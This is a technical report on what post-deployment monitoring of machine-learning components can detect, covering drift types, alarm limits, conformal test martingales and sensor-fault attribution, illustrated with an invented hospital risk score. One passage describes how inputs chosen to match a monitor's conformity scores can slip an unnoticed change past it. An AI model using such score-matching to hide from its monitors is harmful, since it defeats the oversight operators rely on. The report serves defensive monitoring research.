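# What monitoring of deployed machine-learning components can and cannot detect

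## What a monitor compares, and what can change around a learned component

A learned component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour has been fitted to data by an algorithm. Examples include an image classifier in a car and a score that ranks hospital patients by risk. Programmers write the surrounding software, but nobody writes the rule that maps the component's inputs to its outputs. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, points out that engineers can therefore specify the component's intended behaviour only in part, and cannot guarantee it in every case. Tests before release cover only the cases that the testers had at the time. Monitoring checks the component on live data after release, for as long as it is in service.

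Much of what can go wrong lies outside the model. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, distinguish the model, a function whose parameters come from data, from the machine-learning system around it. That system includes the data sources, the code that prepares the inputs, the servers, the application that uses the predictions and the people who act on them. A fault in any of these can spoil the result even if the model has not changed.

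### An invented hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, a model scores every ward patient once an hour for risk of deterioration. Its inputs are five vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and temperature) and the latest results of three blood tests (lactate, creatinine and white-cell count). The score is the estimated probability that the patient will move to intensive care or die within the next 24 hours. If it is 0.15 or higher, the system pages the senior nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. The hospital fitted the model to two years of its own records.

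*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a real score of this type. eCARTv5 predicts the same two events over the same 24 hours from demographics, vital signs, documentation and laboratory values. Its developers built it using 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals.

A model like this is a formula that returns a number for any complete set of inputs. Suppose a blood-pressure cuff reads 15 points too high, so that a dangerously low 88 is recorded as a reassuring 103. The model returns 0.06, an ordinary score for a ward patient. Conventional software monitoring measures response time, availability and error rates, and all of these would be normal. Naveed and colleagues make the general point that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of its predictions falls.

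### What a monitor does

A monitor computes a quantity, called the monitored signal, from what it can observe. This might be the average breathing rate on the wards last week, the share of scores above 0.15, or the model's error rate. The monitor compares the signal with reference data, which define what counts as normal and usually come from training or from an early period of service. If the signal differs from the reference by more than a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or another program responds.

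Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the comparison of data as

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

where P_ref is the distribution in the reference data, P_cur the distribution in a recent window, δ a measure of the distance between them and ε the threshold. If 8% of scores reached 0.15 in the reference period, 14% did last week, and the hospital set ε at four percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm. Where true outcomes are available, the same authors give a more direct rule: alarm when a performance measure on recent cases falls more than a fixed margin below its value on the validation data. A common choice of measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

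What a monitor detects depends on its reference data. If the blood pressure cuff already read 15 points high when the hospital collected that data, biased readings would match the reference, and repairing the cuff would set off the alarm.

Three further terms describe how well a monitor performs. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a change and the alarm. A blind spot is a change that doesn't alter the distribution of the monitored signal, so no threshold on that signal can reveal it. Attribution is deciding what caused an alarm, which determines the right response. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop and an alarm goes off. Three different causes could produce the same statistical alert. A marketing campaign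 may have temporarily drawn in older shoppers, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format upstream while the visits continued, in which case the data feed needs repair.

### Inputs, outcomes and labels

The literature on monitoring describes most changes with two symbols. X stands for the inputs to the component and Y for the true outcome.

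P(X) is how often different inputs occur. If 20 of every 100 ward patients breathe faster than 24 times a minute in spring and 35 do in winter, P(X) has changed. Such a change is an input shift, also called covariate shift or data drift.

P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is how often each outcome Y occurs given the same inputs X. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with fast breathing and raised lactate deteriorate, and that only 20 do after the hospital adopts a better early treatment. Their readings on arrival are the same as before, but P(Y|X) has changed, which is called concept shift or concept drift.

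A label is the true outcome for one case. If the model scores a patient at 14:00 on Monday and the patient goes to intensive care at 09:00 on Tuesday, the label for that score is "deteriorated". If the patient stays well, the label is not available until 14:00 on Tuesday, when the 24 hours are up. Many systems wait far longer or get labels for only some cases, and Leest and colleagues note that monitors must then rely on indirect signals. Labels can also mislead. If a page brings a doctor in time to prevent the deterioration, the record will show that the patient stayed well, and the score will look like a false alarm.

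The two kinds of shift often occur together. Guan and colleagues imagine a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then moved to a hospital where 20% do. Suppose septic patients have the same distribution of readings in both places, and so do non-septic patients. Septic-looking readings become more common, so P(X) changes. P(Y|X) changes too, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of sepsis for any set of readings by (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90), which is 2.25. A patient whose correct score was 0.10 in the old hospital should get 0.20 in the new one. The model would still rank patients in the right order, but it would understate every risk and so lose its calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed rates.

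### From the patient to the outcome

Between a patient's condition and the result of acting on a score there are several links, and trouble can enter at each. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, gives a compact formula for the early ones. He wrote it for industrial sensors, but it fits a thermometer on a ward equally well:

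y = D(h(x) + b + n)

The quantity of interest, such as the patient's real temperature, is x. The instrument applies its measurement function h to x, then adds a constant bias b and random noise n to produce a reading. The data path D is everything that happens to the reading on its way to the software. When the path works correctly, D changes nothing. The model receives the value y.

A sensor fault is a change in h, in b or in the size of n while x is unaffected, and it can happen without anything breaking. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, includes a switch of laboratory hardware among the events that can make predictions fail. If a new analyser gives slightly higher values for the same blood, that is a change in h. A data-path fault is a change in D, in which the path repeats an old value, drops a value, replaces it with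 zero or alters its units. When x itself changes, the change is in the world, and the instrument and the path are both working correctly. Klymenko proves that some of these changes produce identical readings on a single sensor.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much the data path affected a model in use at the University of Michigan. The model predicted infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They ran it for a year on a live data feed, then extracted the same patients' data again from the research warehouse, where records arrive later and more complete. The AUROC was 0.767 on the live feed and 0.783 on the warehouse data. It had been 0.778 on warehouse data from the year before, so the drop from that year came entirely from the feed, though it was small and not statistically significant. Calibration, in contrast,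 worsened mainly between the two years. The Brier score, an average squared error of the predicted probabilities for which lower is better, rose from 0.163 to 0.186 on warehouse data and was only slightly higher, at 0.189, on the live feed. A study of one model at one hospital cannot show whether the data path or change over time matters more in general, but its method isolates the effect of the path by comparing the same patients over the same months.

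Changes in the world can arrive quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the days three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each health system. The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the increase came from a drop in the census, from 10,159 patients to 6,634. The earlier 953 daily alerts would have made up about 14% of the smaller number. But alerts also rose, to 1,363 a day. The mix of patients had changed, which is an input shift. Counting alerts does not show whether the extra ones were correct, which depends on P(Y|X).

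Model error is a wrong output from correct inputs in an unchanged world, and it may be present from the first day of service. A changed component, by contrast, is one in which someone has replaced the model or something it depends on. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, feature definitions, data interfaces, thresholds and software dependencies among the things that can alter what the user sees.

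Then a person or a rule acts on the score. This step can make a good model perform poorly. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts for a time, and when *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* added muting to its evaluation, the area under the curve was 0.53, close to guessing. This was probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come nearer the onset of sepsis. Requirements can also change at this step, when people want something different from the component or weigh its errors differently, whether or not any data have changed.

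In the invented hospital, one failure of each kind might look like this.

| Source | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Instrument | A worn oxygen probe reads three points too high, so patients short of oxygen get low scores. |
| Data-path fault | Between instrument and model | After a network outage the laboratory interface keeps re-sending Tuesday's lactate results as new ones. |
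| Input shift | World, P(X) | The hospital opens a transplant ward, and the training records contain almost no transplant patients. |
| Concept shift | World, P(Y\|X) | A new virus makes patients collapse within hours from readings that used to precede recovery. |
| Model error | Model | The model has always understated the risk of young patients, whose blood pressure stays normal until late. |
| Changed component | Model or its software | The supplier installs a version overnight whose scores run lower, and the paging threshold stays at 0.15. |
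| Changed requirement | Decision and its purpose | The hospital sets up a night response team and now wants earlier pages, though patients, readings and model are as before. |

### Where the list comes from

The seven sources draw on two older classifications. One comes from research on self-adaptive software, meaning programs that change their own configuration while they run. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design as a feedback loop that monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a new configuration and executes it. For example, a network of battery-powered sensors might adjust its settings to save energy. The quality of these adjustments depends on the loop's information, so researchers in the field began to catalogue the ways that information could be wrong.

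*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) sorts fifteen sources of uncertainty into four groups: the system itself, its goals, the context in which it runs, and the humans involved. It puts "noise in sensing" under context, with uncertainty about the surroundings themselves. This is awkward for monitoring, because staff often need to find out whether the patient's temperature rose or the thermometer drifted. The list of seven therefore keeps sensing separate from context.

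Kläs started from the learned component. His three classes are model fit, data quality and scope compliance, and one of his examples is software that recognises traffic signs. The errors it makes even on good test images belong to model fit. Errors caused by darkness, low resolution or poor focus belong to data quality. If a model tested on German signs is used on American roads, it is outside its intended scope, and the German test results no longer support any claim about its accuracy. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the same classes to medicine. It uses testing for model fit, a model of how performance varies with input quality for data quality, and monitoring for scope compliance.

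The two classifications can be laid side by side. The correspondence is an interpretation of their definitions, and some cells are a loose fit.

| Source | Group in Weyns and colleagues | Class in Kläs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Context (noise in sensing) | Data quality |
| Data-path fault | No clear entry; nearest is noise in sensing | Data quality |
| Input shift | Context (execution context) | Scope compliance, or data quality if the new inputs are only poorer |
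| Concept shift | Context (execution context) | Scope compliance |
| Model error | System (simplifying assumptions, automatic learning) | Model fit |
| Changed component | System (model drift) or humans (multiple ownership) | None |
| Changed requirement | Goals (future goal changes) | None |

The last column has gaps because Kläs asks how far to trust the output of a given model for a given purpose, which holds both the model and the purpose fixed. Both change over years of service. Weyns and colleagues allow for a third party that alters its part of a system without telling the owner, and for goals that change with customers' needs, regulations or markets. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* similarly lists data acquisition, patient populations, clinical knowledge and user requirements as things that can change once a model is in routine use.

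Many texts draw the boundary between a concept shift and a changed requirement differently from this report. Guan and colleagues, for example, classify new clinical guidelines that give the same patient features a different label as concept shift. This fits the formal definition, since P(Y|X) in the records changes. But the guidelines change how patients are classified, not the course of their illness, so under the definitions above this is a changed requirement. The hospital can learn of it by reading the guidelines when they are published, long before enough new labels have accumulated for a monitor to raise an alarm.

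## Why some changes leave no trace in the monitored signal

When new guidelines change the definition of sepsis, the change doesn't affect any patient's pulse or temperature, so a monitor of vital signs can't detect it. Any monitor can miss changes in this way, because its alarm depends only on the signal it monitors.

### A ceiling on every alarm rule

Let P be the distribution of the signal before a change and Q its distribution afterwards. An alarm rule picks out a set A of signal values, such as all weekly averages above a threshold, and raises the alarm when the signal falls in A. The false-alarm rate is P(A), the probability of A when nothing has changed, and the detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

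TV(P, Q) = max over all A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no values in common. Since "the alarm goes off" is one of the events over which the maximum runs, every rule obeys

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

In the invented hospital, the share of scores reaching 0.15 rose from 8% to 14%. If the signal is whether one score reaches 0.15, the distance is 0.06. A rule that raises the alarm at every high score has a false-alarm rate of 8% and a detection rate of 14%, and no other rule on that signal has a wider gap. Pooling cases helps a great deal. Among 400 independent scores, an alarm at 44 or more high ones would go off in about 2% of normal windows and about 97% of changed ones, so the distance for the count is about 0.95. (Hourly scores from the same patient resemble each other, so a real ward would need a longer window.)

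Pooling cases does not help detect a change if the cases are independent and the signal from each has the same distribution before and after the change, because the joint distribution is then also the same for any number of cases. An alarm that goes off in 5% of normal weeks will still go off in 5% of weeks after the change, so it gives no evidence that the change happened.

More computation does not help either. If the monitor computes a statistic from each input, any set of values of that statistic corresponds to a set of inputs. The distance between the statistic's distributions before and after the change therefore cannot exceed the distance between the input distributions. Depending on how well the statistic is chosen, it can preserve most of the difference between the input distributions or lose all of it.

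### A rule that reverses

Suppose a component receives one number X, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The true outcome Y is 1 when X is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model has learned this rule exactly, so its accuracy is 100%. Then the rule reverses, and Y is 1 when X is below 0.5. The model still returns 1 for every X above 0.5, so every answer is now wrong.

Accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%, but the inputs still have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. Half of the outputs are still 1, and the model's confidence in each is unchanged because it depends only on X. Half of the outcomes are also still 1. The change can be detected only by comparing an output with the outcome of the same case. The error signal has moved from always 0 to always 1, a distance of 1, which is the largest possible, so a single labelled case is enough to reveal the change.

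This is a pure concept shift, with no input shift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call concept shift real drift and input shift virtual drift, and note that only virtual drift can be considered without labels. They also warn that a model's error rate is only loosely linked to real drift. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that the model returns 1 above 0.5 while the true threshold is 0.4, so it wrongly returns 0 for the 10% of cases in between. If the true threshold then moves to 0.6, the model wrongly returns 1 for the cases between 0.5 and 0.6, and its error rate is still 10%. Its errors, previously all missed cases, are now all false positives, which would matter a good deal in a hospital.

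In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested monitoring signals on 1.37 million Lending Club loans covering 11 years. Lenders may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower repays. He made artificial changes to the data and tracked four signals that need no labels: the distribution of the scores, the distribution of the input features, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how undecided they are) and the distribution of the model's confidence. When he altered the features, the population stability index, a common measure of distance between two binned distributions, rose by up to 1.84 for the features and up to 0.92 for the scores. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as drift. When he altered only the relation between features and repayment, all four signals changed by exactly zero in every time window. This result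 was certain in advance, as Solozobov acknowledges by calling it a structural verification. The experiment doesn't measure how often only this relation changes in real credit markets, and a recession that makes borrowers default more often would probably also change who applies.

### Uncertainty scores do not escape

Many models return an uncertainty with each prediction. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, examined whether some summary of these uncertainties, such as their average, can reveal that a model has stopped working. The model studied ranks up to 100 US stocks. A second model, g, estimates from each stock's inputs xᵢ how far wrong the ranking is likely to be, so the summary is computed from g(x₁), …, g(x_N).

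Her theorem applies the limit above to this case. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of all N inputs together, before and after the change. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the rate of correct silence. For any detector that reads only the uncertainty scores,

best balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ)

The AUROC here measures how well a summary separates working periods from broken ones. Under pure concept shift, δ is zero and the best possible AUROC is 0.5, which is exactly the value for the mean, the median, the spread or any other summary, however many stocks there are. The bound also covers running totals over many days and disagreement between two fixed models, because all of these are functions of the inputs.

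Sanderink calls the impossibility "folklore" in research on drift, and the proof needs only two classical facts about total variation. She claims only her extensions as new: a result on why averaging fails when there are few cases and they move together, a reading of the bound for models refitted every month, a test of the boundary on images, and a monitor that uses early, partial outcomes.

For the image test she trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where it reached 93.88% accuracy. She first used 95 sets of 10,000 photographs corrupted with blur, noise and similar damage. Seven published label-free methods and her own all distinguished the sets the classifier handled accurately from those it did not, with AUROCs of at least 0.982. She then kept the same 10,000 clean photographs and shuffled their labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's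 average loss ranged from 0.458 to 16.260, but all eight methods had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. As with the loans, this result follows from the design, because the photographs did not change and the methods do not use labels. A comparison method that used the true errors scored 1.000.

The stock data are a real but less clean test. Averages of the uncertainty scores picked out bad days with an AUROC of about 0.55, while an index built from the ranking's past results reached about 0.72. These results agree with the theorem but don't confirm it, because nobody can check that the joint distribution of the inputs stayed the same. The joint distribution can change even if each stock's inputs keep their own distribution. If the stocks start to move together, as they tend to in a crisis, δ is above zero and a monitor of their correlations could in principle detect the change.

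### Conformal test martingales

Besides detecting changes, a monitor that runs for years needs to control its false alarms, since even a rare one will occur eventually. The conformal test martingale is a monitor with a guarantee on false alarms. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a form of gambling.

The first step is to choose a conformity score, a function that turns each case into one number α. The score might be the distance from the case to the nearest training case or, where labels are available, the outcome minus the prediction.

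Next, the monitor ranks the new score among all n scores so far, its own included. The resulting p-value is

pₙ = (number of scores below αₙ + θ × number equal to αₙ) / n

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 of 200 scores are lower than the newest and none of the others equals it, the p-value lies between 0.150 and 0.155. As long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

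The third step is a bet against that uniformity. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each p-value multiplies it by

f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

With ε = 1, the gambler bets on large p-values: a p of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a p of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. With ε = −1, the gambler bets on small p-values, and with ε = 0, the gambler doesn't bet. If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Vovk and colleagues divide the capital equally among the three values of ε and redistribute 1% of it at every step, so the gambler doesn't need to know in advance whether the p-values will be large or small.

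The alarm goes off when the capital reaches a threshold C. If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/C (Ville's inequality). With C = 100 it is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If the probability of reaching 100 were above 1%, a gambler who stopped there would finish, on average, with more than the starting capital of 1, which is impossible in a fair game. After a real change, the capital can grow fast. If every p-value were 0.9, a gambler who bet everything on ε = 1 would pass 100 at the fourteenth case.

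How fast it grows in practice depends on the score. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then fed them red ones, in 1,000 simulations with C = 100. The alarm came after a median of 29 red wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training wine. The median was 70 when the score was outcome minus prediction from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and 222 when it was the absolute value of that difference, which discards the direction of the error. With the absolute error of one other model, the median was 720, and in at least a quarter of the runs the alarm had not come after 1,000 red wines.

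The basic method can also be slow to detect a change after a long calm period, because the gambler tends to lose money during the calm and must first win it back. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the calm. Their remedy starts a new bet at every moment, which reduces the growth to the logarithm of that length. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address another cause of delay, which is that cases from after the change join the pool used for ranking and make later cases look normal. Their method builds on one that ranks each score against a fixed reference set, and after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier versions. These improvements speed up detection only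 when the p-values depart from uniformity.

### Large changes with uniform p-values

Exchangeable cases give uniform p-values, but cases that are not exchangeable can give them too. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructed a large change that leaves the p-values uniform. In the example, X and Y follow a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is ½, so the expected Y for a given X is X/2. The conformity score is the true probability density of Y given X, which is the ideal score for making predictions.

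After 10,000 cases he moved the means to (2, 2). The expected Y for a given X became 2 + ½(X − 2), or X/2 + 1, so the old formula, X/2, was now wrong, and the gambler's capital passed 10²⁵⁵. In a separate run he moved the means to (20, 10), far enough that the old and new cases formed two separate clusters. The expected Y became 10 + ½(X − 20), which is still X/2. The distribution of the scores did not change, so the p-values stayed uniform and the capital dwindled as it would have without the change. Any move along the line y = x/2 has the same result.

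This score, which uses labels and is built on P(Y|X), misses an enormous change in P(X), whereas the input statistics in the reversed-rule example missed a change in P(Y|X). The predictions remained valid and their intervals grew no wider, so the monitor was arguably right not to raise an alarm. Vovk and colleagues take that view of input shifts that a model withstands, since no retraining is necessary. But the example assumes that the same formula holds for every X. A fitted model with no training data near X = 20 is not guaranteed to give valid predictions there, and its owner would want to know that such cases had begun to arrive.

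A second paper gives the general rule. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry proves that, for independent cases and a fixed score, any change that preserves the distribution of the score leaves the p-values uniform. No betting strategy can then detect it. He also measures how much of a change is hidden. Let P be the old distribution of cases and T the new one, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Then

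D(P, T) = D(scores under P, scores under T) + average over s of D(P among cases with score s, T among cases with score s)

The monitor has access to the first term on the right but not the second, which is the difference among cases that receive the same score.

His demonstration used a simple classifier trained on handwritten digits, which reached 92.6% accuracy. The conformity score was the classifier's confidence in the digit it chose. He replaced each digit in the test stream with one of the five handwritten letters whose confidence scores were closest to that digit's. The classifier could only label these letters as digits, and the gambler's capital followed the same path as for real digits. When he fed in letters without matching their scores, the capital grew exponentially and the monitor detected the change at once. Hiding the letters therefore took deliberate selection by someone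 who knew the score, so the result is more about attackers than about ordinary drift, which would have to match the scores by accident.

An appendix to the same paper contains a case that matters more in practice. The correlation is now 0.8, so the prediction for a given X is 0.8X, and the score is again the density of Y given X. That density depends on the size of the prediction error but not its sign. In one construction, the means move towards (9, −2) while the error sizes keep their old distribution. Outcomes used to fall above and below the prediction equally often, but after the change almost all of them fall below it, by about 0.48 on average. P(Y|X) has changed and the predictions are biased, yet the monitor raises no alarm, even though it has the labels needed to detect the bias. Using the signed error as the score would have revealed the bias, which is consistent with the slow response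 of absolute errors in the wine test.

### What this means for the choice of score

A score that is ideal for prediction can therefore be a poor one for monitoring. The ideal score for detecting a change is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a case after the change divided by its probability before. With that score, the hidden term for that change disappears. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2025) proves a version of this for pure input shift, where the best score is the ratio of the new input density to the old one.

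Computing the ratio requires knowing the change in advance. Suppose the hospital expects the share of fast-breathing patients to rise from 20% to 35% in winter. The ratio score is 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 for a patient who breathes fast and 0.65/0.80 ≈ 0.81 for anyone else. This is the best score for detecting that change, but it is useless for any change that leaves the share at 20%, such as a fault in the oxygen probes. Simpler statistics have the same limitation. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas observe that a monitor designed to detect a change in the mean is not guaranteed to detect changes that leave the mean intact.

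One response is to use several scores. Adding the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the old data relative to their spread, was enough to detect the move to (20, 10). Hallberg Szabadváry considers both mixing such scores into one and running a separate monitor for each. Separate monitors must share the allowance for false alarms. For a total of 1%, each of two monitors needs a threshold of 200 and each of ten needs a threshold of 1,000, which delays detection. He cautions that a mixture may have blind spots too. For most systems, it is probably sensible to pair a score computed from the inputs, which needs no labels and responds to unfamiliar cases, with a signed error, which responds once outcomes arrive.

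### Which signals each source can move

The table below shows which signals each of the seven sources can affect when everything else is held fixed. Its entries follow from the definitions of the sources. "Must" means that the distribution of the full signal changes, though a monitor that reduces the signal to one number may still miss the change. "May" means that whether the distribution changes depends on the case.

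Integrity checks test the form of the data and the software: permitted ranges, time stamps, repeats, gaps and version numbers. The second-sensor signal is the difference between two independent instruments on the same scale, only one of which fails. Input statistics describe the values that reach the component, and output statistics describe what it returns. "Labels" means labelled cases, each with its input, output and true outcome. Because a model error may have existed since the first day, the model-error row compares the signals with the required behaviour rather than with earlier data.

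Several entries need explanation. In the reversed-rule example, an instrument that returned 1 − X instead of X would leave the inputs uniform and ruin the accuracy just as the reversed rule did. A second sensor would distinguish the two causes, but if both sensors send their readings through the same faulty path, the difference between the readings may not change. An interface that swaps two patients' lactate results doesn't change the distribution of lactate results. A genuine but extreme reading can fail a range check. An input shift must change the labelled cases, but only because they include the inputs, and the error rate may stay the same. A supplier may replace a model without changing its version number. A new requirement affects the labels only if it redefines the outcome, and it appears in the record of requirements only if someone keeps that record up to date.

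| Source | Integrity checks | Second sensor | Input statistics | Output statistics | Labels | Record of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | May | Must | May | May | May | Cannot |
| Data-path fault | May | May | May | May | May | Cannot |
| Input shift | May | Cannot | Must | May | Must | Cannot |
| Concept shift | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Must | Cannot |
| Model error | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | May | Must | Cannot |
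| Changed component | May | Cannot | Cannot | May | May | Cannot |
| Changed requirement | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | May | Must, if kept up to date |

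## Sensor faults and corrupted data

A single blood-pressure reading of 103 may be correct, or it may come from a faulty cuff. A series of readings can sometimes settle the question, because instruments and data paths fail in characteristic ways. In October 2026 Klymenko worked out which failures a series can reveal. With a subscript t for the time of each reading, his formula is

yₜ = Dₜ(h(xₜ) + bₜ + nₜ)

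As before, x is the real quantity, h is the instrument's measurement function, b is its bias, n is its noise, and D is the data path. For an accurate instrument, h(x) = x. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation σₜ.

Fault sizes here are in noise units, where one noise unit is the normal value of σ. For example, if a thermometer's readings of a steady temperature have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, a fault of four noise units is 0.4 °C.

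### What each fault looks like

The last column gives the sizes that Klymenko used when he injected these faults into test signals.

| Fault | Term | Appearance in the readings | Injected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias step | b | A jump to a new level | 4 to 10 noise units |
| Drift | b | A steady slide | 0.02 to 0.08 units per sample, for 100 to 300 samples |
| Noise growth | σ | Wider scatter around the same level | 2.5 to 5 times the normal noise |
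| Sticking | h | One value repeats | 30 to 200 samples |
| Saturation | h | Readings flatten against a ceiling | 200 to 400 samples |
| Spike | D | One reading far from its neighbours | 6 to 15 units |
| Replayed segment | D | A run of old readings arrives again | 10 to 40 samples |
| Zeros | D | 0 in place of the reading | 1 to 3 samples |
| Dropout | D | No reading | 5 to 20 samples |

Most of these patterns rarely come from the measured quantity itself. For example, noisy readings almost never repeat a run of earlier readings to the last digit, so an exact repeat suggests a fault in the data path. Increased noise is a less clear sign of a fault on a hospital ward, where an irregular heartbeat widens the scatter of heart-rate readings even though the sensor is working. Bias steps and drifts are hard to attribute to the sensor because real quantities also change suddenly or gradually.

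### Two causes with identical readings

Klymenko's first proposition is about jumps. Take a thermometer with an accurate h and a working data path, and compare two events:

1. The patient's temperature rises by a, and the thermometer stays as it was. The reading becomes (x + a) + b + n.
2. The patient's temperature stays as it was, and the thermometer's bias rises by a. The reading becomes x + (b + a) + n.

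The two sums are equal and the noise has the same distribution in both, so the two series of readings have the same distribution. No test on the readings can distinguish the two series better than chance, however long the series are.

His second proposition replaces the jump with a gradual change that begins at time t₀ and grows by β with every sample. The term β(t − t₀) can be a trend in the real temperature x or a drift in the bias b, and the sum x + b is the same either way. The proof requires only that the real quantity can change that fast.

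### A limit on speed

If an engineer knows that the measured quantity can't change by more than ρ between consecutive samples, then it can't change by more than mρ over m sampling intervals. Any larger change in the readings must come from the instrument or the data path.

One of Klymenko's simulated processes is a water tank whose pump can change the level by at most 0.15 noise units per sample. A real change of 4 units therefore takes about 27 samples (4 ÷ 0.15). With one sample per second and a noise unit of 0.5 cm, the pump needs about 27 seconds to change the level by 2 cm. If the gauge shows a lasting 2 cm jump within five seconds, the gauge is at fault.

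Noise makes the limit less precise. Klymenko's software compares the median of five readings with the median five samples earlier. The true value in the water can change by up to 0.75 units in that time, and he allows another 2.4 for noise, about three standard deviations of the difference between two such medians. The software therefore treats a jump above 3.15 units as an instrument fault. In tank tests with bias steps of different sizes, it attributed 24% of 2-unit steps to the instrument, 89% of 4-unit steps, and at least 97% of steps of 5 units or more. Without the speed test, it attributed none of the bias steps to the instrument.

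The method depends on a correct value of ρ, which is easier to find for a pump than for a patient, because heart rate can double within seconds when an arrhythmia starts. The speed limit also cannot detect slow drift. A gauge that drifts by 0.05 units per sample stays well within the limit of 0.15 for the water.

### A second measurement

Detecting drift requires a second source of data. In the tank, this could be a flow meter that measures how fast the level should be changing. Summing its readings gives a reconstructed level that does not depend on the gauge. The gap between the gauge and the reconstructed level stays constant when the water rises, but grows by β per sample when the gauge drifts.

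The flow meter's noise also accumulates in the sum, but random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of samples. With a drift of 0.05 units per sample and a flow-meter noise of 0.05 units, the gap after 100 samples is 5 units and the accumulated noise is 0.5. After 400 samples, the gap is 20 units and the noise is 1. Klymenko's second proposition is therefore that any drift, however slow, eventually becomes distinguishable from a real trend.

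The proof assumes that the rate measurement has no bias. A constant error in the flow meter would also add up over time and look exactly like a drifting gauge. Klymenko's software limits this accumulation by moving the reconstructed level 0.5% of the way towards the gauge reading at every sample. However, this correction also limits the gap that a drifting gauge can produce. Under a steady drift of β units per sample, the gap levels off at about 199β, and the software attributes it to the instrument only when it exceeds 2.5 units. If the drift is slower than about 0.013 units per sample, the gap stays below that threshold on average. In the tank, this limit corresponds to some 23 cm an hour, so a gauge that loses its calibration over weeks would drift far too slowly to be detected.

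A duplicate sensor avoids the accumulation altogether. If two accurate gauges measure the same water, subtracting one reading from the other removes x:

y₁ − y₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (n₁ − n₂)

Real changes in the water, fast or slow, don't affect the difference between the two sensors' readings. The noise in a single difference has a standard deviation of √2 units, so the average of 50 differences has a standard deviation of 0.2. At one reading a second, a bias of one unit is therefore clear in less than a minute. Identifying which sensor has failed requires a third, so that the faulty one can be found by majority vote.

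Comparing redundant sensors reveals only faults that they do not share. Two gauges of the same model may receive the same faulty software update at the same time, and the difference between their readings then stays at zero. On a hospital ward, heart rate from the electrocardiogram and pulse rate from the oxygen probe make a better pair because the two sensors work on different physical principles.

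### Testing attribution on 2,942 faults

Klymenko implemented these ideas in software and tested it on two simulated processes, the tank and a heated vessel. For each channel, the software learns the normal noise from 300 samples and sets its thresholds on another 300. It then runs several detectors side by side. Six identical readings in a row count as sticking. Four readings in a row that each exactly match a recent value count as a replay. A reading more than 4.5 noise units from the median of the last 11 is a candidate spike.

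For level changes, the software forecasts each reading and calculates z, the forecast error divided by its expected standard deviation. A running sum then accumulates the errors:

g = max(0, previous g + z − 0.5)

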